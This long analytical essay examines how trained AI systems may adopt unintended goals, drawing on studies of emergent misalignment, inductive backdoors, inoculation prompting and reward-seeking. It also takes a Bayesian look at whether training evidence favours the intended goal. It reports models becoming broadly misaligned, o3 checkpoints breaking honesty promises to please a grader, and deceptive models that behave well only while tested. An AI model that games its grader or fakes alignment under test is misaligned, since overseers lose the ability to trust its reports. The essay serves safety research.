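*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that learners should sometimes distrust simple solutions, because a trivial solution to a problem that has defeated engineers for decades probably relies on a superficial feature of the training cases. Such a solution can do well on held-out test data if the same feature is present there. The paper proposes using a small network to detect shortcuts. If the small network can solve a hard task, the data probably contain a shortcut.

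Sometimes the candidate goals are equally simple. In the mazes with red doors, "door" and "red" are each a single feature. Brown and Young's maze agents faced a similar choice, because each training goal had both a color and a shape. An agent that learned to reach a red cross could go on to seek crosses, red things, or only red crosses. When the researchers offered it pairs of other objects, shape usually influenced its choices more than color. Crosses had the strongest effect of any feature and black had the weakest.

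Earlier studies also found that image networks of this type rely on shape, so the result is probably not peculiar to these mazes. This preference for shape would help a designer who wanted an agent to find crosses but not one who wanted it to find red things, so it doesn't favor the intended goal in general.

Training history also mattered. Most of the agents went through a second stage of training with a different goal, and they kept some attraction to features of the first goal even if the second goal did not share them. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's attraction to it, and the agent learned less about the new feature as a result. For example, an agent that had learned to seek crosses would learn less about color when it was then trained on a cross of another color. Reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences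 considerably. Nostalgebraist's argument about the year-dependent coding model assumed that order makes little difference, which was false of these small agents but may be true of large language models.

### Narrow lessons with broad results

Language models already have many concepts when fine-tuning starts, and may use any of them to account for new examples. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which is called *emergent misalignment*. The training examples fit "write insecure code" and "behave badly" equally well, and the model learns something closer to the second.

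In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful advice in a narrow field, such as medicine, and the models became misaligned in general. To find out why, they added a penalty for changing the models' answers on other subjects. With this penalty, the models learned to give bad medical advice and little else. So a network can represent the narrow solution, but ordinary training doesn't find it.

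They compared the two solutions in three ways:

- **Efficiency** is how well a solution fits the training examples for a given amount of change to the model. The general solution fit them better.
- **Stability** is how well the fit survives when researchers disturb the learned change with random noise. The general solution lost less of its fit.
- **Influence on ordinary text** is how much the learned change affects the model's predictions on the kind of text it originally trained on. The general solution affected them more, which suggests that it draws on a distinction the model already used.

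These measures depend on what the model learned earlier, so a model with different earlier training might learn the narrow solution more easily. Unlike description length, they don't depend on a choice of language.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found it hard to teach a model only the narrow lesson. In tests on one model and one subject, none of 29 learning-rate schedules made the model better aligned in general without fitting the training data less well.

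The effect can depend on details that look unimportant. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this result depended on the lengths of the responses in the training data. When the researchers equalized the lengths without changing the content, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. They also found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of emergent misalignment. The preference for general misalignment is real in several experiments, but its size in any one of them may partly reflect a correlated feature that nobody intended to study.

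Harmless examples can also cause broad generalization. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century in conversations unrelated to birds. For instance, it might name the electrical telegraph when asked about recent inventions. In another experiment, they trained a model on 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and true of many other people, but the model took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned.

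The intended lesson about birds requires only a list of old names. The hypothesis "It is the nineteenth century" covers the same examples using a concept the model already had. This fits the suggestion that what matters is how easily a learner can specify a hypothesis, given what it already knows. Both hypotheses are also natural to a human reader.

### The same outputs under a different description

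The prompt that accompanies a training example can change what a model learns from it. In *inoculation prompting*, designers use the training prompts to ask the model for a trait they don't want it to have, then leave that instruction out when they use the model.

In a demonstration from *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English when the instruction was absent. This is probably because the instruction already made Spanish likely, so training had little to correct there. The prompt didn't call for capitals, so the model had to change its usual behavior to produce them.

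The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without a special instruction, the models showed no broad misalignment, and they behaved well when told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

This resembles Goodman's point about description, but calling an emerald "grue" does not alter the emerald or what the gemologist saw, whereas adding an instruction changes the training record even if every output stays the same, because the instruction is part of the network's input. The record fits both "always write bad code" and "write bad code when told to be evil" only if the prompts tell the network to be evil. Designers can therefore add an instruction to give the network a convenient alternative to the hypothesis they want to avoid.

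The alternative is conditional, and the condition may be wider than the designers wanted. Telling the inoculated models "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also did so to some degree, although neither sentence mentions malice. The models had learned to show the trait in some circumstances, as the 2024 coding model with the switch did, and the training prompt did not fully determine which ones.

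### How an unrewarded trait can spread

Reinforcement learning makes outputs more probable when they earn a high reward. If those outputs tend to share some other trait, the trait becomes more common too, even though the reward never depended on it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that anyone can recognize from the output alone, the change in its average level after one training step is

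$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

Here $s$ is how much of the trait an output shows, and $\omega$ is the output's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait gain more probability than outputs without it.

Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions that come with a suggested answer. Out of 100 answers, 50 follow the suggestion and 50 don't. Of those that follow it, 30 are correct, and of the others, 20 are. A training step makes every correct answer 1.2 times as probable and every wrong one 0.8 times as probable. The share that follows the suggestion is then

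$$\frac{30 \times 1.2 + 20 \times 0.8}{100} = 0.52.$$

It rose from 50 to 52 percent, though the reward depended only on correct arithmetic. If the suggestions had usually been wrong, it would have fallen.

Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Traits that went along with good answers became more common, those that went along with bad answers became rarer, and a trait that no answer showed could not spread. They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with suggestions that were right between 10 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. They measured how far the model deferred to the user by changing which wrong answer the prompt suggested on 512 test questions. The equation closely accounted for the changes in deference over 100 training steps.

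The equation accounts for each step once the new probabilities are known, but it does not by itself predict where a long training run will end. It does describe how a proxy can become more likely without any special preference for it. The proxy only needs to be present at the start and correlate with reward.

### Models that follow their grader

Reward itself is a possible goal for a model, and it matches what training rewards in every case. A *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training, and a model that works out what its grader scores highly can do well on any task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior.

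Reward-seeking is different from *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives examples of each without the other. A simple game-playing agent may steer a boat in circles to collect points, without any concept of reward. A coding model may see a way to cheat on a test, work out that the grader would probably catch it, and write honest code instead. That model behaves as its designers intended, but it might cheat if it expected no one to check.

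More varied training cases don't necessarily rule out an unintended goal. In CoinRun, moving the coin makes "go right" fail. No training case makes "do what the grader rewards" fail, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader will do whatever the designers decide to reward. A model with this goal would behave differently from one with the intended goal only if it had different beliefs about the grader.

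Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed those beliefs. Their method works as follows:

1. They write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which imply that the grader prefers one thing and the model's users or developers prefer the opposite.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents.
3. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
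4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each does what its grader supposedly prefers.

Most of the preferences were about harmless matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so that a model could not simply imitate behavior described in them.

The two parties' preferences had to be opposed because an earlier version of the method, in which the documents described only one party's preference, had failed. In that version, one test model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Its behavior changed as much as if its goal had been to obey the law. With opposed preferences, the method correctly identified whom each of three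 test models had learned to please.

The researchers then applied it to *checkpoints*, or saved copies, from different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents instead put users, developers and the law in conflict, the results changed comparatively little during training.

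Another test forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task. In one condition, the documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, they said the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
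|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The beliefs about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint could be honest, but its honesty depended largely on whether it believed the grader favored honesty.

The open model gpt-oss-120b gave a similar result. The unmodified model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for a version trained to cheat on tests.

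Evidence from inside other models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite findings by Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in around 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward, so the representation was helping it score well.

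There are several reasons for caution about the o3 result. The tests covered only coding tasks, and a model may attend to its grader when coding but not in conversation. The fictional documents may have favored one party in a way the researchers failed to notice. The method also can't distinguish a model that wants a high score for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that do equally well in training, and says there is no particular reason to expect it over the others.

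The result may also be specific to certain models. The blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* but did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or been too weak to reason about its grader, but the replication alone can't show whether either is right. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, thinks current models tend to converge on reward-seeking, but the evidence for this is much stronger for some of the leading companies' models than for models in general.

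### Why varied training may favor general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework that quantifies the pressures making a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

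As a simplified example, suppose a model starts out 1,000 times as likely to use a habit that works on only one kind of task as to reason about its grader, which works on every kind. Training lasts 20 rounds, and a strategy's weight doubles in each round where it earns a reward.

| Kinds of task | Rounds per kind | Growth of each habit | Growth of grader reasoning | Final weight of grader reasoning relative to a habit |
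|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 1/1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | about 1,000 | about 1,000,000 | about 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | about 1,000,000 | about 260 |

Each row has the same total amount of training. Grader reasoning stays rare with one kind of task, but with ten it easily outweighs each habit, because every round strengthens it, while only two strengthen each habit.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gave a similar result. The rarer grader reasoning was at the start, the more varied the training had to be for that reasoning to dominate, and the boundary was nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. Real training is more complicated because strategies compete and a model may stop improving on tasks it has mastered.

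This argument counts against narrow habits, but it doesn't by itself favor reward-seeking over the intended goal. Doing what the designers want also works on every kind of task, if the grader rewards it. The two goals then grow equally fast, and whichever was more common at the start stays more common. The grader's mistakes favor reward-seeking, because a model that follows the designers loses reward whenever the grader is wrong. Varied training therefore makes the grader's accuracy more important.

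Some evidence suggests that training on general traits can generalize the way designers want. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to replicate an OpenAI study that had rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction. After 100 steps of training, the open model GPT-OSS-20B improved on subjects it had not trained on and on separate alignment tests. It also became harder to corrupt with requests to play a harmful character. The effect was much weaker in other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data were not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

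### Which goals the findings favor

The findings fall into three groups when one asks whether the learned rule was the one the designers wanted.

| Result | What the network tended to adopt | Which goal this favors |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial traits in GPT-OSS-20B | good behavior beyond the training subjects | intended goal |
| Inoculated models with ordinary prompts | good behavior, with the bad trait still available | intended goal, within limits |
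| Bad advice in one field | bad behavior in general | rival goal |
| Outdated bird names | a nineteenth-century point of view | rival goal |
| Late o3 checkpoints | what the grader was thought to reward | rival goal |
| Functions of seven inputs | simple functions, often simpler than the target | whichever is simpler |
| Objects in mazes | shape more than color | whichever depends on shape |
| Deference to suggested answers | more or less of it, depending on how it went along with reward | depends on the training cases |

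The results in the first and third rows may both come from a preference for general rules. In both experiments, the model extended a narrow lesson to its behavior in general. Designers want this when the lesson is honesty, but not when it is bad medical advice. Like a preference for natural goals, a preference for general rules makes goals that switch at arbitrary dates less likely, but it gives little reason to expect honesty rather than a desire for reward.

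The favorable result for beneficial traits is also harder to interpret than the unfavorable result for o3. A model that had learned to please graders might do well on alignment tests because they look like something a grader would score. Samyani and Jozdien's use of new subjects makes it unlikely that their model merely memorized good answers, but the model could still have learned to please graders. Applying Højmark and colleagues' method to the improved model would test this more directly. If the model stayed honest even when it believed that its grader rewarded dishonesty, then its good behavior would not depend on pleasing the grader.

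## When a preference among rival goals counts as evidence

A system's training record can't favor the intended goal over a rival, because both goals predict the same record. A preference that researchers have measured in other networks is a different kind of evidence, and it might favor one goal over the other. Bayes' rule, which Mingard and colleagues used to predict what their small networks would learn, lets us calculate what the record and the preference each contribute.

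### What a perfect training record changes

Suppose that before training, a system's designers sort the goals it might end up with into four groups. They give the intended goal a probability of 0.30, a correlated proxy 0.20 and a grue-like goal 0.01. The remaining 0.49 goes to goals that would lead to a mistake in at least one training case. These numbers are only illustrative. The system then makes no mistakes in training.

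Bayes' rule combines these priors with the likelihoods, $P(E \mid H)$, which measure how probable each hypothesis $H$ makes the evidence $E$. The philosopher Elliott Sober warns against confusing a hypothesis's likelihood with its probability in *The probabilistic turn*, a chapter of his book on Ockham's razor. If you hear noises in your attic, the hypothesis that gremlins are bowling up there has a high likelihood, because bowling gremlins would be noisy, but it has a low probability.

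The first three goals predict perfect behavior in training, so each has a likelihood of 1. The excluded goals have a likelihood of 0. The probability of the evidence is therefore 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.51, and dividing each of the three priors by 0.51 gives the new probabilities.

| Goal | Before training | Likelihood | After a perfect record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 0.30 | 1 | 0.59 |
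| Correlated proxy | 0.20 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Grue-like goal | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Excluded goals | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

The intended goal was 1.5 times as probable as the proxy before training and 30 times as probable as the grue-like goal, and it still is. Dividing Bayes' rule for the intended goal $I$ by Bayes' rule for a rival $R$ shows why:

$$\frac{P(I \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid I)}{P(E \mid R)} \times \frac{P(I)}{P(R)}$$

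The evidence changes the odds only through the likelihood ratio, which is 1 for any rival goal, no matter how many training cases there are.

Sober's example of a tuberculosis test shows how much the likelihoods matter. One person in a thousand has the disease, and a positive result is 48 times as probable for someone who has it as for someone who doesn't. One positive result raises a patient's probability of having tuberculosis from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent, and a second raises it to about 70 percent. If the test came out positive equally often for sick and healthy people, a hundred positive results would leave the probability at 0.1 percent. Good behavior in training is likewise equally probable under the intended goal and a rival, so it gives no reason to favor either one.

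### Raising a probability and favoring a hypothesis

Most Bayesians say that evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability. By this definition, the training record confirms the intended goal, but also the proxy and the grue-like goal. Sober reaches the same result for emeralds in *No Model, No Inference*. Green emeralds confirm both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", as long as nobody was certain beforehand that the examined stones would be green. Goodman had held that green emeralds confirm only the first.

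Whether the intended goal gets more confirmation than its rivals depends on how we measure confirmation. Sober subtracts the old probability from the new one, which gives a gain of 0.29 for the intended goal, 0.19 for the proxy and 0.01 for the grue-like goal. Each gain is the old probability multiplied by 0.96, so the intended goal gains most only because it started highest. If we divide the new probability by the old one instead, all three goals score 1.96.

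*Likelihoodists* avoid the issue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, they compare hypotheses only by the ratio of their likelihoods, and only when those likelihoods are objective. In their view, the training record favors the intended goal over each excluded goal but not over any rival. They don't say how probable the intended goal is.

Some philosophers also want a stricter notion of confirmation, on which evidence confirms a hypothesis only if it makes the hypothesis's claim about unexamined cases more probable. This rules out cases where finding that the examined emeralds are green raises the probability of a hypothesis about all emeralds only by making its claim about those stones certain, while its claim about the rest becomes no more probable.

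Sober uses colored balls to show that evidence can make a generalization more probable without making its unobserved cases more probable. Suppose someone draws two balls, and green-green, green-red, red-green and red-red are equally probable. If the first ball is green, the probability that both are green rises from 1/4 to 1/2, but the probability that the second is green stays at 1/2.

With goals, the two probabilities can even move in opposite directions. Take a new case in which the intended goal leads to good behavior, while the proxy and the grue-like goal lead to bad behavior. Some of the excluded goals may do well here. In the mazes with red doors, for instance, an agent that wanted blue things would fail in training but would go straight to a blue door. If the excluded goals lead to good behavior in the new case nine times out of ten, the probability of good behavior before training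 is

$$0.30 + 0.49 \times 0.9 \approx 0.74.$$

After a perfect record, the probability of good behavior in this case is 0.59. That is lower than before the record, even though the intended goal has become more probable. If the excluded goals instead led to good behavior only one time in ten, the probability would rise from 0.35 to 0.59. So a higher probability for the intended goal doesn't guarantee that the system has become more trustworthy in a particular new situation.

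### Simplicity as a general rule

The odds of 1.5 to 1 came entirely from the starting probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, so those probabilities need justification. Sober doesn't think a person's prior confidence can justify them, because people who say they find a hypothesis plausible are only describing themselves, which isn't evidence for the hypothesis.

A traditional answer is that simpler hypotheses deserve higher priors. Seminar slides by Brendan Fleig-Goldstein describe the version proposed by the physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys. Jeffreys ranked possible laws by how many adjustable numbers they contain, so one could give straight lines a probability of 1/2, parabolas 1/4, cubics 1/8 and so on. Karl Popper objected that a straight line is a special case of a parabola and so can't be more probable than a parabola. The objection fails if "parabola" excludes straight lines. More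 seriously, Jeffreys gave no argument for the rule, except perhaps that people could not learn from experience without something like it.

Sober rejects any such general rule. He accepts that scientists often have good reason to prefer the simpler of two hypotheses, but thinks the reason is always some fact about the subject. In *Let's razor Ockham's razor* he discusses musk oxen, which form a circle with the adult males on the outside when wolves attack. One explanation is that herds that formed circles outlasted herds that didn't. The biologist George Williams proposed instead that each animal does what is best for itself, since a large male can fight a wolf but a calf does better to run behind the males. He preferred this explanation because it was simpler.

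Both explanations predict that the oxen will form a circle, so this behavior doesn't favor either. Sober reconstructs Williams's argument as one about priors. Population geneticists had found that traits that help the group but harm the individual evolve only with great difficulty. This is a fact about how natural selection works, and calling an explanation "parsimonious" adds nothing to it. Similarly, when two goals predict the same behavior in a trained network, a fact about the training process may favor one of them.

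Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, generalizes the point. He holds that there are no universal rules of induction, and that facts about a particular subject make an inference about it good. His example is a line of bird tracks on a beach, with left and right feet alternating. One two-legged bird could have made the line, and so could two one-legged birds hopping one behind the other. People choose the single bird and may say that it is the simpler hypothesis. But farther along the beach, tracks cross the sand in every direction. The hypothesis with the fewest birds is that one bird made them all, yet hardly anyone would accept it. In both places, people rely on their knowledge that one-legged birds are rare and flocks are common.

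Norton adds that a rule favoring short descriptions is a good guide only if the descriptions are written in a language that suits the facts, and that the grue language does not suit them.

In *Ockham's Razors*, a review of Sober's later book, Daniel Steel describes two defenses of simplicity that Sober accepts, neither of which assumes that simple hypotheses are more probable. Sometimes the simpler hypothesis has a higher likelihood, and sometimes simpler models predict new data more accurately because they are less sensitive to noise in the old data. Neither defense helps us choose between rival goals, because rival goals have equal likelihoods by definition and the usual estimates of predictive accuracy are for new data from the same source as the old.

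Steel thinks Sober is too quick to dismiss a third approach, Kevin Kelly's, which holds that starting with the simplest hypothesis is an efficient way to reach the truth. Norton accepts simplicity as advice about what to test first, since simple hypotheses are often easier to refute. This is good advice when mistakes do little harm. But a designer who provisionally assumes that a powerful system has the intended goal may discover the mistake only when the system does something irreversible.

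### Training as a chance process

Sober thinks prior probabilities are uncontroversial when the hypotheses describe possible outcomes of a chance process. If a doctor wants to know whether a patient with a red rash has measles or mumps, the prior for each disease is how common it is in the population. Newton's law of gravitation has no such prior, because no chance process picked it from a set of possible laws.

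A trained network is more like the patient than like the law of gravitation. Training usually starts from random parameters and presents the cases in a random order, and researchers can repeat it, so the share of runs that end with a certain goal is an objective quantity they can estimate. "Networks trained this way usually learn the intended goal" is a claim about a training process, and it is evidence about a particular network in the same way that a factory's failure rate is evidence about a particular light bulb. The claim doesn't imply that the world is simple, or that simple hypotheses are generally true.

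Suppose the designers consider two hypotheses about their training process. On hypothesis A, 80 percent of the runs that fit the training record produce the intended goal and 20 percent produce the proxy. On hypothesis B, the percentages are reversed. The designers give A a probability of 2/3 and B a probability of 1/3, which yields the original odds of 1.5 to 1 in favor of the intended goal. They then train five more copies from new random starting points and test which goal each copy learned.

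Finding the intended goal in four of the five copies is 64 times as probable under A as under B. This result would raise the probability of A to 0.99 and the odds for the original system to 3.9 to 1. The grue-like goal stays at 0.02 in the table, on the assumption that the tests provide no information about it.

| Evidence | Intended goal | Proxy | Grue-like goal | Odds of intended goal to proxy |
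|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1.5 |
| Perfect training record | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| Also, four of five copies have the intended goal | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| Or, four of five copies have the proxy | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

So a measured preference can be evidence for or against the intended goal. A Bayesian will say that the first result favors the intended goal over the proxy by a factor of about 2.6 (3.9 divided by 1.5). A strict likelihoodist will agree that the result favors A over B by a factor of 64, but may not endorse the factor of 2.6, because it also depends on the probabilities the designers first gave to A and B.

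In practice it is hard to decide which runs count as relevantly similar, because the experiments on measured biases found that a network's preferences can depend on its size, its earlier training and how researchers set its starting parameters. One shortcut is to extend the evidence that learned functions tend to be simple to the goals of advanced systems, but that inference needs its own evidence. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which imperfectly aligned systems can cause catastrophes, and notes that calculating the probability of one would require a prior over the proxy goals a system might have. It suggests a prior that favors simple goals, based on the evidence about learned functions. But researchers measured simplicity in the functions networks compute, and a function that is simple by their measure need not correspond to a goal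 that is simple by another measure.

The calculation with five copies is also odd because the designers had to find out what the copies learned by testing them in cases where the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behavior, and they could have tested the original system in the same cases. Measured preferences matter most when no such test is possible. Designers then have to assume that a preference they observed for goals they could test also holds for goals they can't, or that a preference observed in today's systems also holds in later ones.

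### The grue-like rival of a measured preference

Suppose that every measurement so far has favored the intended goal, and let $c$ be a level of capability just above that of any system measured. Two generalizations fit all the measurements:

- Training favors the intended goal.
- Training favors the intended goal in systems below $c$ and a rival goal in systems above it.

The second is to the first as "grue" is to "green". Measuring a more capable system refutes this version, but we can construct another with a higher $c$. The same problem applies to the reply that the preferences of training methods have usually carried over from smaller systems to larger ones, because that is also a generalization from past cases and has a grue-like rival.

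One could reply, as with Arvan's argument, that all empirical knowledge is in the same position. Sober thinks it is a mistake to ask which beliefs based only on past experience and pure reasoning make "green" more reasonable than "grue", and compares this to asking which types of butter can cut a diamond. Preferring "green" requires an assumption about how the future is related to the past, such as that emeralds share a microstructure that determines their color.

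Norton also tries to stop the regress. As Skeels summarizes his answer in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, facts justify the rules of induction in each field, and facts, unlike beliefs, do not need justification. This may explain what makes an inference good. If training favors the intended goal at every level of capability, then the inference from today's systems to future ones is good. But designers can act only on their beliefs about the facts, and their beliefs about future systems do need justification.

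The reply from ordinary knowledge therefore succeeds against a general skeptic, but some extrapolations are still safer than others. A drug trial on adults gives less reason for confidence about infants than about other adults, because doctors know of ways infants' bodies differ.

### Is a jump in capability like a date?

Nobody knows of any mechanism that would make emeralds blue in 2040, but more capability could change which goal a system pursues, or how it acts on that goal, in at least three known ways. A level of capability is therefore a less arbitrary reason for doubt than that date.

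Flaws in the training score matter more as models become more capable. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between the score and what the designers want. A weak model may earn most of its reward by doing the task properly only because it can't find a way to score higher.

New abilities can also create situations that training never covered. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on repairing the CoinRun agent, gives an example in his interview with Daniel Filan, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. A system gets a reward for pictures of happy people. In every training picture, the smiling people have the word "happy" written across them and the others have the word "sad". The system then learns to change the text, so it can produce a picture of a frowning person with "happy" written on it. Its own new ability has separated the goal of showing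 smiling people from the goal of showing the word "happy", without a date passing or anyone changing its surroundings. Armstrong connects this with Nate Soares's idea of a "left turn", a point at which a system's capabilities become much easier to generalize than its values.

Finally, some rival goals produce good behavior in training only if the system is capable enough. Weaker systems can't scheme, for example, so finding no schemers among them is little evidence about systems that can. The sparsity theorem has a similar limit, since it gives no guarantee once a feature that the learned rule depends on changes a lot.

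How much reassurance the measurements provide depends on where one expects trouble. Divide the range of capability into ten steps, and suppose there is a probability of 0.20 that the preference reverses at one of them. If each step is equally likely to be the one, and six steps have passed without a reversal, the probability that a reversal is still to come falls to

$$\frac{0.08}{0.80 + 0.08} \approx 0.09,$$

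and the probability that it comes at the very next step is about 0.02. But suppose that the entire 0.20 belongs to the seventh step, because that is where systems first become able to deceive their testers. The six earlier results then leave it at 0.20.

More capability might also help. A system that can do science should notice that a coin placed away from the right-hand end of the level distinguishes between two hypotheses about its task, and it could ask which one its designers meant. Some alignment researchers expect that any system capable enough to be very dangerous would be able to do this. But this ability is not enough, because a system that wants to reach the right-hand end could understand that its designers meant the coin and have no reason to ask.

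A jump in capability is therefore a better reason for doubt than a date on the calendar, because people can explain how the jump would make a difference. The three mechanisms don't show that the preference will reverse, but they give researchers something to look for as systems improve, such as whether a model has begun to reason about its grader, as later o3 checkpoints seemed to do.

### Hubinger's remark about deception

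The same uncertainty weakens arguments from inductive bias. Discussing the coding model whose behavior changed with the year, Hubinger argued that only such arguments count against deception arising in the first place, and that they provide little defense if they are uncertain (quoted in *AI Sleeper Agents*).

Suppose someone has an argument that training produces a deceptive system only once in 1,000 runs, and is 90 percent sure that the argument is sound. If it is unsound, they would put the probability of deception at 20 percent. Their overall probability is

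$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.2 \approx 0.021.$$

Nearly all of this probability comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Even if the argument implied only one deceptive system in a million runs, the total would still be 2 percent. Lowering it much further would require more confidence in the argument or evidence of another kind.

Hubinger is right that an uncertain argument leaves a substantial risk when the possible harm is large. The argument still lowers the probability, which would be 20 percent without it. More good behavior of the usual kind can't remove the remaining risk. In the 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson observes that any model a reputable company releases will already have said in testing that it wants to be helpful, harmless and honest. A sincere model would say this, and so would one that knew it was being tested and was waiting for a better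 moment.

Inductive bias is one possible source of evidence about a finished system, but researchers can also examine its internals and test it in cases that were not in the training record.

### Testing in distinguishing cases

Suppose the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behavior in one distinguishing case. A system with the intended goal behaves well 95 percent of the time, and a system with the proxy does so 10 percent of the time. The grue-like goal's condition for switching isn't met, so a system with that goal also behaves well 95 percent of the time. The table shows what happens if the system passes the test once and then again.

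| | Intended goal | Proxy | Grue-like goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| After passing one test | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| After passing two tests | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Two tests nearly eliminate the proxy. The grue-like goal gains a little of the probability the proxy loses, but the intended goal is still exactly 30 times as probable as the grue-like goal. Tests of this kind remove particular rivals without changing the intended goal's odds against the others.

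The second test counts as full additional evidence only if its result is independent of the first, given the system's goal. The tuberculosis calculation needs the same assumption. A system that recognizes tests and behaves well in all of them will pass the second for the same reason it passed the first, so a long series of passes may provide little more evidence than a single pass.

Designers also have to know which cases to try. Armstrong suggests using new, unlabeled cases to find them. In one demonstration, each training picture has one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros labeled "zero" or two ones labeled "one". A person sees two possible features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a network could rely on any of hundreds, such as the upper left curve of the top zero. If new pictures show a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits no longer match, and the learner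 should form one candidate rule for each. If the new pictures instead combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it should form different candidates.

A person's answer provides the evidence for one candidate over the other, and the unlabeled pictures only show which question to ask. The repaired CoinRun agent learned to go for the coin this way, after a person chose between two images. Without an answer, an agent can still act cautiously by pursuing both candidates, such as by collecting the coin and then running to the end of the level. This doesn't work when the goals conflict, as telling users the truth and telling them what they want to hear sometimes do.

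This approach doesn't rely on the network preferring the right goal. In another demonstration, smiling faces always came with a red bar and frowning faces with a blue one. Color is much easier for a network to learn than facial expression, but the method still produced one candidate based on color and another based on expression.

Armstrong hopes the same approach will work for goals about the real world. If a system gets a reward for videos of happy people, the hypothesis that it should fill the universe with such videos fits the training data perfectly. He thinks this hypothesis always fits best, but that designers could rule it out fairly easily, and that the next best would be close to what they want, which is for actual people to be happy. The goal of making actual people happy fits the videos far better than any goal about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He says he believes this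 strongly but has not proved it. His argument also assumes that ruling out the first hypothesis leaves no others like it, such as filling the universe with convincing actors.

### Looking inside the system

When designers can't test a case in which rival goals would lead to different behavior, they may still find a difference inside the network. A goal that switches in a certain year requires some mechanism that responds to the year. If they traced everything that affects a system's choices and found no such mechanism, they would have evidence against the grue-like goal before that year arrived.

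Nobody can trace a large network by hand, so researchers train other networks to help. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a difficulty with this in their 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge". In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. The system includes a network that predicts what will happen. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the video looks normal, but the predicting network might still represent what the thief did. The designers therefore train a *reporter*, a second network that reads the first one's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

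The designers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the right answer. At least two possible reporters would answer all of those cases correctly. One translates what the predicting network represents into an answer. The other predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when that person would be wrong, which is when the designers most need the reporter.

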